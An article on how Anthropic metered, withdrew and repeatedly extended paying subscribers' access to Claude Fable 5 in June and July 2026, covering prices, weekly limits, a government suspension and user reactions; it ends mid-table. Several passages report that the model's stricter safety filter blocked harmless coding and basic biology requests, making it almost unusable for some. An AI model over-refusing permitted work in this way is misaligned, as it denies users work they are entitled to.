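# Anthropic's repeated extensions of Claude Fable 5 access for paying subscribers, June to July 2026

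## How paid Claude plans meter use

In July 2026, Anthropic twice postponed the date when paying subscribers would lose access to Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. The cutoff moved from July 7 to July 12 and then to July 19, according to the technology site Noqta. Android Authority (2026) reported that on July 20 the model became a standard part of the more expensive plans, while subscribers to the cheaper ones had to pay for it based on usage.

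Claude subscribers pay a fixed fee for a limited allowance, which some models and tasks use up faster than others. The July deadlines were about whether Fable 5 use should count against that allowance or be billed separately.

### Fable 5 and the price of a token

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. In the launch post, it rated the model as more capable than any it had previously made generally available, with Claude Opus 4.8 next. Opus had been the top tier for ordinary customers until Fable 5 opened one above it. (Claude Mythos 5 is the same system with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserves it for vetted organisations.) Opus 4.8 also replies in place of Fable 5 when Fable 5's safety filters flag a request, for instance about cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic put this at fewer than 5% of sessions.

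Anthropic marketed Fable 5 for long jobs. It said the model's lead over the other Claude models grew with the length and complexity of the task. The payments firm Stripe, an early customer, reported that the model had converted a codebase of 50 million lines in a day. Long jobs also cost more because of how Anthropic sets its prices.

Anthropic charges by the token, a small chunk of text that AI Directory, a site about AI tools, compares to a piece of a word. Input tokens cover the request, any files and the conversation so far, while output tokens cover what the model produces. Developers who connect their own software to Claude through its API (application programming interface) paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 cost half as much, at $5 and $25, according to Noqta's *Claude Fable 5 Subscription Access Ends July 7* (2026). Anthropic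 also charges subscribers these API rates for any use their subscription does not cover.

Ordinary conversation costs little. A 1,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs three and a half cents on Fable 5. Coding and research cost more because the model processes the same material repeatedly on its way to a result, as a column in the Standard-Examiner of Ogden, Utah, explained. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison ran up $110.42 in API charges in one day trying out Fable 5, according to *Fable 5 in Claude Code*, MCP Directory's guide for programmers. That is more than the monthly fee for the cheaper of the two Max plans.

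### Plans and seats

In the summer of 2026, individuals could choose Pro or one of two sizes of Max. Organisations could take a Team plan and buy a standard or premium seat (a user licence) for each member. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* and *What is the Team plan?*. Anthropic's *Updates to Claude Team* (2026) describes the January 2026 reduction that set the Team prices. The right-hand column shows how much use each plan allows within five hours, as a multiple of Pro's allowance.

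| Plan | US price, summer 2026 | Five-hour allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 a month, or $200 a year | 1 |
| Max 5x | $100 a month | 5 |
| Max 20x | $200 a month | 20 |
| Team, standard seat | $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing | 1.25 |
| Team, premium seat | $125 a month, or $100 with annual billing | 6.25 |

Anthropic has since made Max a single $100 plan, according to its *What is the Max plan?*, and the $200 plan is now a newer one called Ultra.

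The July extensions mostly did not affect large organisations. On a new Enterprise contract, the seat fee covers only access, and Anthropic bills every token at API rates with no usage limit, according to its *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Some organisations still have an older, seat-based Enterprise plan, with standard and premium seats at a flat monthly fee that includes a usage allowance. Anthropic no longer sells this plan and moves the remaining customers to usage billing at renewal, according to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*.

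Customers who paid by the token got access to Fable 5 on June 9 with no end date, and only subscribers on flat fees had a cutoff.

### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

Each flat-fee plan has two simultaneous limits. The five-hour limit starts with the user's first message and resets in full five hours later. The weekly limit resets at a fixed day and hour that Anthropic assigns to the account, so a subscriber who exhausts it one day after the reset must wait six days. Use on the web, in the desktop app and in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, counts toward the same limits. Use of any model counts toward the weekly limit. On Team plans, each member has a personal allowance and cannot transfer the unused part to a colleague.

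How much of the allowance a request uses depends on the length of the conversation, the features used, the model, and the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies. Anthropic also reserves the right to change the limits to manage the computing capacity it has for customers.

The weekly limit is newer than the five-hour limit and followed a dispute over heavy use. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* reported that in the summer of 2025 many developers on the $200 plan lost access after a handful of requests, with no explanation from the company. On July 28, Anthropic announced that weekly limits would apply alongside the five-hour ones from August 28, and estimated that they would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said that some people kept Claude Code running in the background day and night. One user had "consumed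 tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan", according to the announcement, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. In an email to subscribers, which VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic wrote that such habits were "impacting system capacity for all". It also complained of customers who shared or resold their accounts.

A flat fee works as long as customers who use little make up for those who use a lot. "Tens of thousands" of dollars means at least $20,000, which equals a hundred monthly payments of $200. Anthropic's real loss on that customer was probably smaller than this ratio suggests, because it presumably valued the use at API rates, which include any profit margin, and the announcement did not give the number of months. A weekly limit addresses such heavy use by capping what one customer can cost, without changing the fee.

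Anthropic gave the new limits as estimated hours of work. Pro subscribers could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4, a mid-range model. The $100 plan offered 140 to 280 hours and the $200 plan 240 to 480. Anthropic had advertised the $200 plan as twenty times Pro, but it gave about six times Pro's weekly hours for ten times the price. The "20x" in its name refers to usage per five-hour session, so anyone who compares plans by name will overestimate the weekly limits of the larger ones.

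The estimates for Claude Opus 4, then the top model, were much lower, at 24 to 40 hours a week on the $200 plan and 15 to 35 on the $100 plan. *Claude Code weekly rate limits* (2025), which includes a copy of the email to subscribers, shows that Opus 4 had its own weekly limit under the new scheme in addition to the overall one. Anthropic therefore had a precedent for the separate cap it put on Fable 5 in 2026.

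### Usage credits

A subscriber who runs out of allowance can wait for the reset, move to a bigger plan, or buy usage credits. Anthropic charges for these separately from the subscription and deducts from the balance per token at API rates. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, the subscriber turns credits on, buys a balance and can set a monthly spending limit. The subscriber can then keep working past the plan's usage limit without interruption. In organisations on Team and seat-based Enterprise plans, the account's owner decides whether to turn credits on.

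Suppose a programmer gives Fable 5 a task that takes 200,000 input tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, and produces 20,000 output tokens. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the input costs $2 and the output $1, for a total of $3. The same number of tokens on Opus 4.8 costs $1 for input and $0.50 for output, for a total of $1.50.

The example leaves out caching, which stores text the model has already processed so that using it again costs less. Noqta puts the discount at 90% of the input price. If half of the programmer's input came from the cache, the input would cost $1.10 instead of $2. Anthropic's *Buy usage bundles* also lists bulk discounts, from 10% on $50 of credit to 30% on $1,000.

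Three dollars is a lot next to the subscription fees. The $20 that a Pro subscriber pays each month would cover six such tasks on Fable 5, or thirteen on Opus 4.8. One Fable 5 task every working day would come to about $66 a month, more than three times the Pro fee. MCP Directory quotes a subscriber on the $100 plan who went to breakfast and came back half an hour later to find that their work had used up the five-hour limit and about $100 in usage credits. The guide adds that this person was running two sessions at once at the most expensive effort settings, so the example is weak evidence of typical costs.

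Subscribers pay with credits for a model included in their plan only after they use up their allowance, but they pay for any other model from the first token, even in a week when the allowance is untouched. Each announced cutoff would have removed Fable 5 from the plans, so the programmer's $3 would have become an extra charge instead of part of the subscription fee.

### The half-limit cap

Since July 1, 2026, subscribers whose plans include Fable 5 have been able to use at most 50% of their weekly limit on it. All other models draw on the same weekly limit. If that limit were 100 units, a subscriber who had used 50 on Fable 5 would still have 50 for Opus 4.8 and the smaller models, but would have to pay with credits to keep using Fable 5. A subscriber who had first used 80 units on Opus 4.8 would have only 20 left for Fable 5, even though the cap allows 50.

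Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that the 50% available for Fable 5 is a share of the ordinary weekly limit, not an addition to it. The five-hour limit also applies, so a burst of work can reach that limit long before the Fable 5 share is used up.

It is unclear how much use 50 units allow. Anthropic says only that Fable models use up the limits "faster" than its other models, without giving a rate, and Noqta wrote in July that the company had not translated the half into tokens or messages for any plan. MCP Directory told its readers to expect Fable 5 to drain an allowance "roughly twice as fast" as Opus 4.8. That figure is an inference from the token prices. It assumes that Anthropic weighs subscribers' use in the same proportion as it charges developers, which may well be true.

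On that assumption, 50 units of Fable 5 yield as many tokens as 25 units of Opus 4.8. A subscriber who spends the full half on Fable 5 and the rest on Opus 4.8 therefore gets three quarters of the tokens they would get by using only Opus 4.8 that week. The loss in finished work could be smaller, because Anthropic says Fable 5 needs fewer tokens than earlier models for a given job. It could also be larger for subscribers who attempt bigger jobs because the model is stronger.

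If the faster drain matches Fable 5's real cost to Anthropic, a customer who empties the weekly limit costs the company about the same on either model, and the extra expense comes from customers who do not empty it. For example, a week's work that takes 30 units on Opus 4.8 would take 60 on Fable 5 at the assumed rate, doubling Anthropic's cost while the customer's fee stays at $20 or $100. With the half-limit cap, the customer could use 50 units on Fable 5 and finish the work with 5 on Opus 4.8, for a total of 55, so the cap would save Anthropic little. The cap mainly affects people who would otherwise spend nearly the whole week's allowance on Fable 5, and it limits how much of the company's Fable 5 capacity any one of them can occupy.

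Anthropic doesn't publish the numbers needed to work out how the bill divides between moderate and heavy users. In 2025 it estimated that weekly limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. By the time Fable 5 arrived, the Standard-Examiner wrote, users were reporting that they could go through a week's allowance in about two days, including some on the $100 and $200 plans. These complaints don't show what share of subscribers was affected, but they suggest that there were more heavy users than before.

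### The Claude Code bonus

Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limit by 50% for work in Claude Code from May 13, 2026, and the increase was still in effect when Fable 5 came out. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, it applied automatically on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans, wherever a subscriber used Claude Code. It did not raise the five-hour limit or apply to web chat or Cowork, Anthropic's product for office tasks.

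In the units of the earlier example, a subscriber who only programmed could use 150 units in a week, while one who only chatted still had 100. The terms give no formula for a week that included both. They also don't specify whether Fable 5's half would be calculated from the raised limit, which would give a programmer 75 units for Fable 5 instead of 50. The terms prohibit combining the offer with others, which read strictly would rule out the higher figure, but they don't mention Fable 5.

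The weekly bonus is easy to confuse with another change from the same month. In *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and removed a peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max. It attributed both to new computing capacity from SpaceX and other suppliers. The higher five-hour limits let programmers use Claude Code more in a single sitting, and the weekly bonus let them sustain that heavier use for more of the week.

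Anthropic originally set the bonus to end on July 13. When it later postponed the Fable 5 cutoff for the first time, it chose July 12. It later extended the bonus to July 19, and Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* records a further extension to August 31.

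## The launch offer of June 9 and the reduced offer of July 1

### A plan in three stages

Anthropic's launch post ended with the terms for flat-fee subscribers. The Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans would include Fable 5 at no extra cost from June 9 through June 22. On June 23, Anthropic would remove the model from those plans, and subscribers would need usage credits to keep using it. The company aimed to restore Fable 5 as "a standard part of subscription plans" once it had enough capacity.

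Anthropic gave no date for that last stage but wrote that it meant to get there "as quickly as we can". It also did not distinguish between cheaper and more expensive plans, so Pro subscribers had as much reason as Max subscribers to expect the model back.

Anthropic also promised to "extend the included window" beyond June 22 if capacity allowed, and to "communicate any changes ahead of time so users know where things stand."

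Neither promise committed Anthropic to much. Only the company could tell whether capacity allowed an extension, and it gave no figure that outsiders could check. It also set no minimum notice, so an announcement an hour before a change would have met the wording. Still, subscribers could reasonably conclude from the post that if the date moved, it would move later, and nothing in the plan suggested that the window might be shortened.

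Anthropic said it staged the access because it expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Unpredictable demand is a bigger problem with subscribers than with developers, who pay more as they use more and so cover the extra computing. A fixed end date limits how long a bad forecast can hurt the company. Anthropic wrote that it would "rather give access sooner than later", so it did not make subscribers wait until it had the capacity to serve them permanently.

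The end date was public from launch day. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* reported the June 22 and June 23 dates and the plan to bring the model back. Willison (2026), in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, wrote the same day that subscribers had the model until June 22 and would pay extra for it afterwards.

### Early suspicion about the June 23 removal

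Some programmers distrusted the offer from the start. In an online discussion of the launch, one found it odd to offer a model and then take it away, and thought Anthropic was trying to move subscribers to usage-based billing. The same person wondered whether subscription plans would ever include Fable 5 again after June 22. Others thought Anthropic was favouring its business customers over individuals.

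The offer drew suspicion because it resembled a familiar sales technique. In two weeks, a programmer could come to rely on a better model, and on June 23 would have had to choose between paying by the token and going back to Opus 4.8.

On his first day, Willison used tokens worth $110.42 at API rates, all covered by his $100-a-month Max subscription. One session, in which Fable 5 added a feature to a program of his, accounted for $99.26 and 78.2 million tokens. That is about $1.27 per million tokens, against a list price of $10 for input, so most of those tokens must have been cached text at the discounted rate. After June 22, he would have had to pay for the same work with credits.

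Willison was also pleased with the results. He called the model "slow, expensive" and "something of a beast", and felt that several hours with it had produced several days' worth of work. A customer like that might well pay for credits. But he was deliberately testing a new model, and few subscribers would have used as much in a day.

Other people in the same discussion defended Anthropic. One pointed out that the company had been upfront about the end date. Another thought it normal for a company short of computing power to put its most profitable customers first.

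Anthropic's recent conduct gave the sceptics some support. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described a similar change in May, four weeks before the launch. Anthropic was again letting subscribers use Claude through outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which can carry out long strings of tasks unattended, but it now metered that use separately and gave it its own monthly credit. Many replies to the product manager who announced the change were hostile. Some people called it "gaslighting" and said they were switching to Codex, OpenAI's rival coding tool. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

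Axios doubted that "all-you-can-eat" subscriptions could survive software agents, since a person might send dozens or hundreds of requests in a day, while an agent can generate thousands. Axios attributed Anthropic's strictness partly to the company's popularity with the programmers who use agents most, and partly to its struggle to maintain enough computing power.

If Axios was right, the suspicion and the official reason could both be true, because a company short of capacity has a good reason to prefer metered billing. People use less of what they pay for by the unit. The launch plan couldn't show which motive mattered more, since either would have led Anthropic to remove the model on June 23. Anthropic's later decision on whether to return Fable 5 to the plans as its capacity grew would have shown the difference. But the US government intervened before the first stage ended.

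### The suspension, June 12 to June 30

Anthropic received the US government's order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Citing national security, the government barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that the order was an export control directive from the Commerce Department.

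The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers about a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but called the matter a misunderstanding and argued that such a narrow finding didn't justify recalling a model already in wide commercial use.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but American subscribers lost the model too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the directive took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available.

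Anthropic could hardly have given the advance notice it had promised here, and it apologised to customers the same day. Subscribers still lost out, because the window for included access kept running while nobody could use the model, and June 22 passed with Fable 5 still offline.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after the model had been unavailable for 18 full days. People complained about the delay when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the approval on social media, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

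### The July 1 terms

On July 1, Anthropic replaced the June offer with a reduced one. Subscribers' plans would include Fable 5 through July 7, for up to half of their weekly limit. After that, they would need usage credits to use the model.

| | Offer of June 9 | Offer of July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Included access | June 9 to June 22 | July 1 to July 7 |
| Length | 14 days | 7 days |
| Share of the weekly limit open to Fable 5 | All of it | Up to 50% |
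| Individual and Team plans | Pro, Max, Team | Pro, Max, Team |
| Enterprise plans | Seat-based | "Select" plans |
| After the cutoff | Usage credits | Usage credits |

Anthropic's June offer covered every seat-based Enterprise plan. A week after the July offer began, *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (Sharma, 2026) listed only premium seats among the eligible Enterprise subscriptions. This suggests that holders of the cheaper standard seats on those older seat-based contracts had lost included access altogether.

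Anthropic announced the new terms in one sentence of a long post about safeguards and cooperation with the government. It gave no reason there for the cap or the shorter window. It also neither repeated nor withdrew its June promise to extend the window if capacity allowed, or its aim of making Fable 5 a standard part of the plans, so subscribers could not tell whether the launch plan still applied.

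Anthropic may have been preparing the cap before subscribers got Fable 5 back. During the suspension, text found in Claude Code pointed to a weekly allowance for the model. The text was unreleased, so it committed Anthropic to nothing and might never have reached customers, but it suggests that the company was considering a separate limit for Fable 5.

In June, Anthropic had presented included access as the first stage of a rollout that would end with the model permanently in the plans. On a help page about the model, it later called the July offer a "promotion", a term that implies a temporary extra. Subscribers who remembered the launch post had reason to see the July week as the delayed remainder of the June offer.

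Some press coverage overstated the coming change. Android Authority (2026) reported on July 7 that Pro subscribers would be unable to use Fable 5 and limited to lesser models. The article then explained that they could buy usage credits on top of their subscription. Subscribers would lose only the access included in their plan, although for someone unwilling to pay more than $20 a month the result was the same.

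### A stricter safety filter

Fable 5 also came back with a new safety filter, which Anthropic had trained to address the weakness described in the Amazon report. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged harmless requests more often than before during routine coding and debugging. Those requests still went to Opus 4.8.

At launch, Anthropic said its filters were stricter than ideal and that it would work to reduce false alarms. In its June 12 statement, it wrote that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad. The July filter made that complaint more justified, at least for programmers. Anthropic's launch estimate of how often the safeguards intervened predated the new filter, and the company published no new figure with the July terms, so it is hard to say how much of the July week programmers spent with Opus 4.8 after asking for Fable 5.

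### Counting the days

TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* stated the basic complaint in its headline before the model returned, and the dates support it. Anthropic had offered 14 days, from June 9 to June 22. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the launch for Fortune at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 9, and the government's order arrived a little over three days later. Counting both the first and last day, subscribers had the model for at most four days in June. The July offer added seven, for a total of about 11.

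Subscribers had Fable 5 for 11 of the 14 days in the June offer, but the July cap further reduced how much they could use it. Suppose again that a weekly limit is 100 units. Under the June offer, a subscriber who used only Fable 5 could have spent 200 units on it in two weeks. At an even pace, they would have used about 57 units in the four days before the suspension, and the July week allowed them another 50. The total is 107 units, just over half of the original offer.

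Some subscribers lost less. The weekly limit doesn't restrict daily use, so someone eager to try the new model could have used all 100 units by June 12 and received 150 in total. A subscriber who used Fable 5 only for occasional hard problems would never have reached the cap and would have lost only the three days.

Ten of the 14 days were left when the model went offline. If Anthropic had resumed the count on July 1, the window would have run through July 10. For a subscriber who used only Fable 5, ten days at the full limit are equal to 20 days at half of it, so matching the original offer would have meant extending access through July 20. Both dates are later than the July 7 cutoff.

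Anthropic could defend the reduced offer by pointing to the wording of its launch post, which gave calendar dates and never promised a number of days. Included access was due to end on June 22 whatever happened, and subscribers were to pay with credits from June 23. On that reading, the July week was a new offer that Anthropic did not owe anyone. The company also announced the July 7 cutoff on June 30, a week ahead, in keeping with its promise about notice.

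The wording is a weak defence, however, because the dates mattered to subscribers only as a measure of how long they could use the model. Subscribers had not caused the interruption, yet they could not use the model for most of the June window, and in July Anthropic gave them a shorter window with a cap. They had also read in June that the window might be extended. On July 7, Android Authority pointed out that Fable 5 had returned only the week before and would soon be "gone again" for most users.

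## The first extension, from July 7 to July 12

On the morning of July 7, subscribers expected their plans to stop including Fable 5 at midnight Pacific time. At 9:19 a.m. Eastern time, Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) still treated the cutoff as settled.

Subscribers had some reason to think the model would come back. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, had recently written on X that Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 to its standard plans when "capacity allows", but gave no date. Restoring it was the last stage of the June launch plan. Mangalam (2026) had reported the same intention on July 3 in *Claude Fable 5 is leaving subscriptions, but maybe not for good*. Android Authority doubted it would happen soon, since Anthropic had just cut the offer from two weeks to one.

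### Five more days on the same terms

Later on July 7, the Claude account on X announced that included access would continue through July 12. Sharma reported the extension at 11:12 p.m. Eastern, so subscribers had between four and 18 hours' notice before the old cutoff.

The first extension moved the cutoff to 11:59:59 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday, July 12, and left the other terms unchanged. The same plans qualified, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable 5, and anyone who wanted the model after the cutoff would need usage credits. Subscribers did not have to sign up or turn anything on. Sharma's report gives no reason for the extension.

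The announcement also left the Claude Code bonus unchanged. The bonus was then due to end on July 13, so programmers faced losing Fable 5 and part of their weekly limit at almost the same time. In an online discussion of the extension, one subscriber dreaded having usage "cut by a third" that day. Another suspected that the first had misunderstood the half-limit cap. The first subscriber was right, at least about people who worked only in Claude Code, because their weekly limit would have fallen from 150 to 100 in the units used earlier.

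### Plans outside the offer

Anthropic announced the extension for all paid plans, but some paying customers were not eligible. The following week, Outlook Business' *Anthropic extended free promotional access to its Claude Fable 5 AI model* reported the exclusions from Anthropic's support page, and they are consistent with Sharma's July 7 list of eligible plans.

| Customer | Terms for Fable 5, July 8 to 12 |
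|---|---|
| Pro and Max | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |
| Team, standard and premium seats | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |
| Seat-based Enterprise, premium seat | Included, up to half of the weekly limit |
| Seat-based Enterprise, standard seat | Usage credits, if the organisation allowed them |
| Usage-based Enterprise | API rates |
| Developers using the API | API rates |

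The last two groups lost nothing, since they never had a cutoff to postpone.

People with standard Enterprise seats had more reason to complain. Employers paid a flat fee for both standard Enterprise and standard Team seats, and both included a usage allowance, but only the Team allowance covered Fable 5. Noqta had already listed premium seats as the only eligible Enterprise seats under the July 1 terms, so the extension prolonged an existing difference.

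### The rush before the deadline

Many subscribers had hurried to use Fable 5 before access ended, and the extension annoyed some of them. Anthropic apparently did not reset anyone's weekly limit when it moved the date. A subscriber who had already used half of the limit on Fable 5 got no benefit from the extra days until the next weekly reset.

How much such a person gained depended on the reset day Anthropic had assigned to the account. A subscriber whose allowance reset on Wednesday, July 8, got a fresh 50 units for Fable 5 and several days to use them. A reset on Sunday evening gave the same 50 units but left only a few hours to use them. A reset on Monday, July 13, came after the extension had ended, so the subscriber gained nothing from it.

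One subscriber had used 68% of the overall weekly limit in the rush and had to wait five days for the reset, about as long as the extension itself. This person expected to rely more on OpenAI's models that week. Several people thought Anthropic should have reset everyone's limits when it moved the date. A reset would have treated subscribers more equally, but it would have used more computing power than moving the date alone.

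Some subscribers benefited from the rush. A hobbyist who runs a public transport website had Fable 5 write several plans, spent much of a weekend reviewing them, and then left the model to carry them out over the following days. The hobbyist estimated that this produced two weeks' worth of work. Another subscriber had barely tried the model, seeing no point in getting used to something they expected to lose soon.

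Both reactions make sense when access has an end date, and both make demand harder to measure. Some of the heavy use in the first week of July was due to the deadline, and some people who would have used the model if access had been permanent stayed away.

### Fees, lost days and the price of credits

The simplest complaint was about the subscription fee. Sharma noted on July 7 that the planned cutoff would have charged people per use when they already paid for Claude. Willison (2026) made a similar point on July 18, asking why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

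Anthropic had told subscribers from the start that included access to Fable 5 was temporary. But before June, their plans had included the most capable model open to ordinary customers, and a subscriber on the $200 plan could reasonably have assumed that the price covered this. One commenter in the online discussion said that better models had been the reason to stay with Claude, and that without Fable 5 it was now inferior to the competition.

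A few people said they based their payments on whether Fable 5 was available. One had downgraded when the suspension began and upgraded again when the model returned. Another had bought a single month of Claude just for Fable 5 and would not have renewed if access had ended on July 7. A monthly subscription bought on launch day came up for renewal around July 9, so someone who had subscribed that day for Fable 5 now had to decide whether about three more days of access justified another month's fee.

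One person who had bought several subscriptions also complained about lost time. They had planned on about four weekly allowances of Fable 5 but got two, and suspected that Anthropic had cut one short by resetting the weekly limit. Counted in days, the extension more than made up for the suspension, bringing total access to about 16 days compared with 14 in the June offer. But because of the half-limit cap, a subscriber who used only Fable 5 at an even pace would have had about 143 units instead of 200.

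The extra days were also less useful to subscribers whose requests kept triggering the stricter safety filter. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, reported in *Fable's Return and Fallout* that users found basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted than in June. One subscriber wrote that Fable 5 was almost unusable because it generally switched to Opus within two minutes of starting a task.

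According to the Standard-Examiner, subscribers who wanted to continue with usage credits had to buy at least $50 worth, two and a half times the monthly Pro fee. That would pay for about 16 of the $3 programming tasks described earlier, but a Pro subscriber who wanted Fable 5 for one hard problem would still have had to pay the full $50 upfront.

Heavy users faced much higher costs. One person on a plan costing about $200 a month tried paying by the token and found that the same work cost about $500 a day. This person admitted to being an unusually heavy user, so the figure is a poor guide to what typical subscribers would pay. Still, it explains why some of the keenest customers did not see credits as a realistic way to keep the model.

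Some subscribers proposed alternatives. One asked for a plan at $800 to $1,000 a month. Another suggested keeping Fable 5 in the existing plans but having it use up the allowance at four or eight times the rate. Either would have given customers a predictable bill, which credits do not, although a spending limit can cap the total. But the higher rate would have left little to use. If Fable 5 used up the allowance eight times as fast as Opus 4.8, a week's limit would cover only an eighth as many tokens on Fable 5 as on Opus.

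### Replies from other users

Some people defended Anthropic, or at least found its position understandable. One thought the company did not have enough computing power for both its enterprise customers and every hobbyist on the $20 plan, and guessed that 80% of Pro users did not need Fable 5 but would use it as much as they could anyway.

Anthropic had said much the same about capacity since June. The 80% was only a guess, and users' accounts of the model differed. Several had settled on having Fable 5 write a plan and Opus 4.8 carry it out, because the code was about as good and cost less. One experienced Opus user saw no improvement. Another had spent hours with Opus on intermittent faults that Fable 5 then solved in 20 minutes.

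These accounts suggest that many people needed the model only occasionally, for the hardest part of a job. That is a reasonable argument for limiting access but a weaker one for removing Fable 5 from Pro altogether, because occasional use takes up little capacity and the plan's allowance was already small. One Pro user generally reached a limit before Fable 5 could finish a single round of planning and coding.

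In other replies, some subscribers assumed Anthropic was losing the difference between their fee and the API price. Someone objected that API rates need not be close to the company's costs, and that many subscribers probably never use their full allowance. Both points are plausible, but neither changes what customers pay for credits.

Even people who welcomed the extra days complained about the uncertainty. One wanted Anthropic to say whether the plans would include Fable 5 permanently, a demand that grew after the next extension, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash*.

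### The evidence for a backlash

The claim that the extension followed a backlash comes mainly from Android Authority. Sharma's headline included the phrase "after backlash over early cutoff", and an update added to the site's morning article at 1:15 a.m. Eastern on July 8 began "Following backlash online". Neither article quotes a complaint or says how many there were. "Early" may also mislead, because Anthropic had not brought the July 7 date forward, and the cutoff was early only compared with the two weeks offered in June.

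Subscribers were already unhappy before the extension. Before Fable 5 returned, TweakTown had written about the reduced number of days, and programmers had distrusted the plan to remove it since launch day. But the subscribers quoted above from the online discussion were responding to the extension, and Willison wrote after them. Their comments show what people disliked about the cutoff, but they cannot have persuaded Anthropic to move it on July 7.

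DeepLearning.AI also reported that complaints came before the extension, but it misstated the terms. It described the cap as half of a subscriber's usage credits, when the cap applied to the weekly limit. It also wrote that Anthropic had extended "full" access, although the cap remained in place.

Anthropic made no known public statement attributing the extension to complaints. A few people described changing their subscriptions, but there are no published figures for cancellations or downgrades, so it is unclear how much business was at risk. Later in July, Anthropic announced the terms that would apply from July 20. According to The Decoder, it acknowledged then that demand for Fable 5 had been hard to manage and that this had been frustrating for users, but it did not say that their frustration was why it had moved the July 7 date.

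## The second extension, from July 12 to July 19

On Sunday, July 12, the last day of the extended offer, Anthropic announced on the Claude account on X that subscribers would keep Fable 5 until 11:59:59 p.m. Pacific time on July 19. The half-limit cap stayed, and anyone who reached it could still pay with usage credits or switch to another model.

Anthropic again described the offer as covering "all paid plans", but its detailed terms excluded the same customers as before. Arkolith's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access Through July 19* advised readers to check the phrase against the help page. Outlook Business (2026) reported that, according to that page, premium Enterprise seats also included Fable 5 only where the organisation had enabled it.

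Unlike the July 7 announcement, this one also extended the Claude Code bonus, from July 13 to 11:59 p.m. Pacific on July 19. Programmers had worried about losing the model and a third of their weekly limit within a day of each other. The extension delayed both losses but set them for the same night. Anthropic later extended the bonus again, so programmers kept it.

### What a full week was worth

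The seven-day extension benefited subscribers more evenly than the earlier five-day one. Weekly limits reset every seven days, so each account had one scheduled reset between the old cutoff and the new one. Everyone who had used up their Fable 5 share would get another 50 units for Fable 5 before July 19, though some would have much longer to use them than others, depending on their reset day.

The Free Press Journal (2026), an Indian newspaper, reported that Anthropic also reset rate limits across its user base around this time. Subscribers who had rushed to beat the July 7 cutoff had asked for a reset. The newspaper gave no exact date and did not say whether the reset restored the share for Fable 5.

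The extension brought total included access to as many as 23 days, compared with 14 in the June offer. For a subscriber who used only Fable 5, the half-limit cap cancelled the gain. At an even pace and without any extra reset, that person could have used about 193 units by July 19, while the June offer would have allowed 200.

Android Authority's *Claude just delayed the Fable 5 paywall again* (2026) described the week as essentially a free trial extension. That was accurate for occasional users, because they got nine more days than Anthropic had first offered and probably never reached the cap. The heaviest users, however, had only just recovered what they lost in June.

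### When the announcement came

The Free Press Journal wrote that Anthropic announced the extension early on July 13, shortly after the old cutoff. If so, Anthropic let the offer lapse before announcing the extension and broke its launch promise to announce changes ahead of time.

The newspaper was wrong about this. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and the announcement's ID shows that it was posted at about 10:02 a.m. Pacific on July 12, when subscribers still had about 14 hours of included access left.

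Other reports support that date. Willison (2026) quoted the announcement in full in a blog post dated July 12, and Arkolith also placed it on Sunday. Android Authority published its article at 1:08 a.m. Eastern on July 13, which was 10:08 p.m. Pacific on July 12, almost two hours before the cutoff.

Time zones probably caused the confusion. At 10:02 a.m. Pacific it was already 1:02 a.m. on Monday in Taiwan, so *Claude Fable 5 模型推廣二度延長，無額外收費多用一週至 7/19* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology site TechNews, correctly dates the announcement July 13 by local time. In India it was 10:32 p.m. on Sunday, and the cutoff was at 12:30 p.m. on Monday. Anyone there who took "through July 12" to mean midnight local time would have thought the offer had expired about 12 hours before it did. Android Authority made a similar but smaller mistake when it wrote that access had been due to end "yesterday", since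 it was already July 13 in New York but the old offer was still running.

### Two extensions or three

The Free Press Journal called this the second extension in a week and the third since launch. Outlook Business, Arkolith and TechNews counted two. The total depends on whether the July 1 offer, which Anthropic announced on June 30, counts as an extension.

| Announced | Old cutoff | New cutoff | Notice before old cutoff | Count since July 1 | Count since launch, with the July 1 offer |
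|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | June 22 | July 7 | None, as June 22 had passed | Not counted | First |
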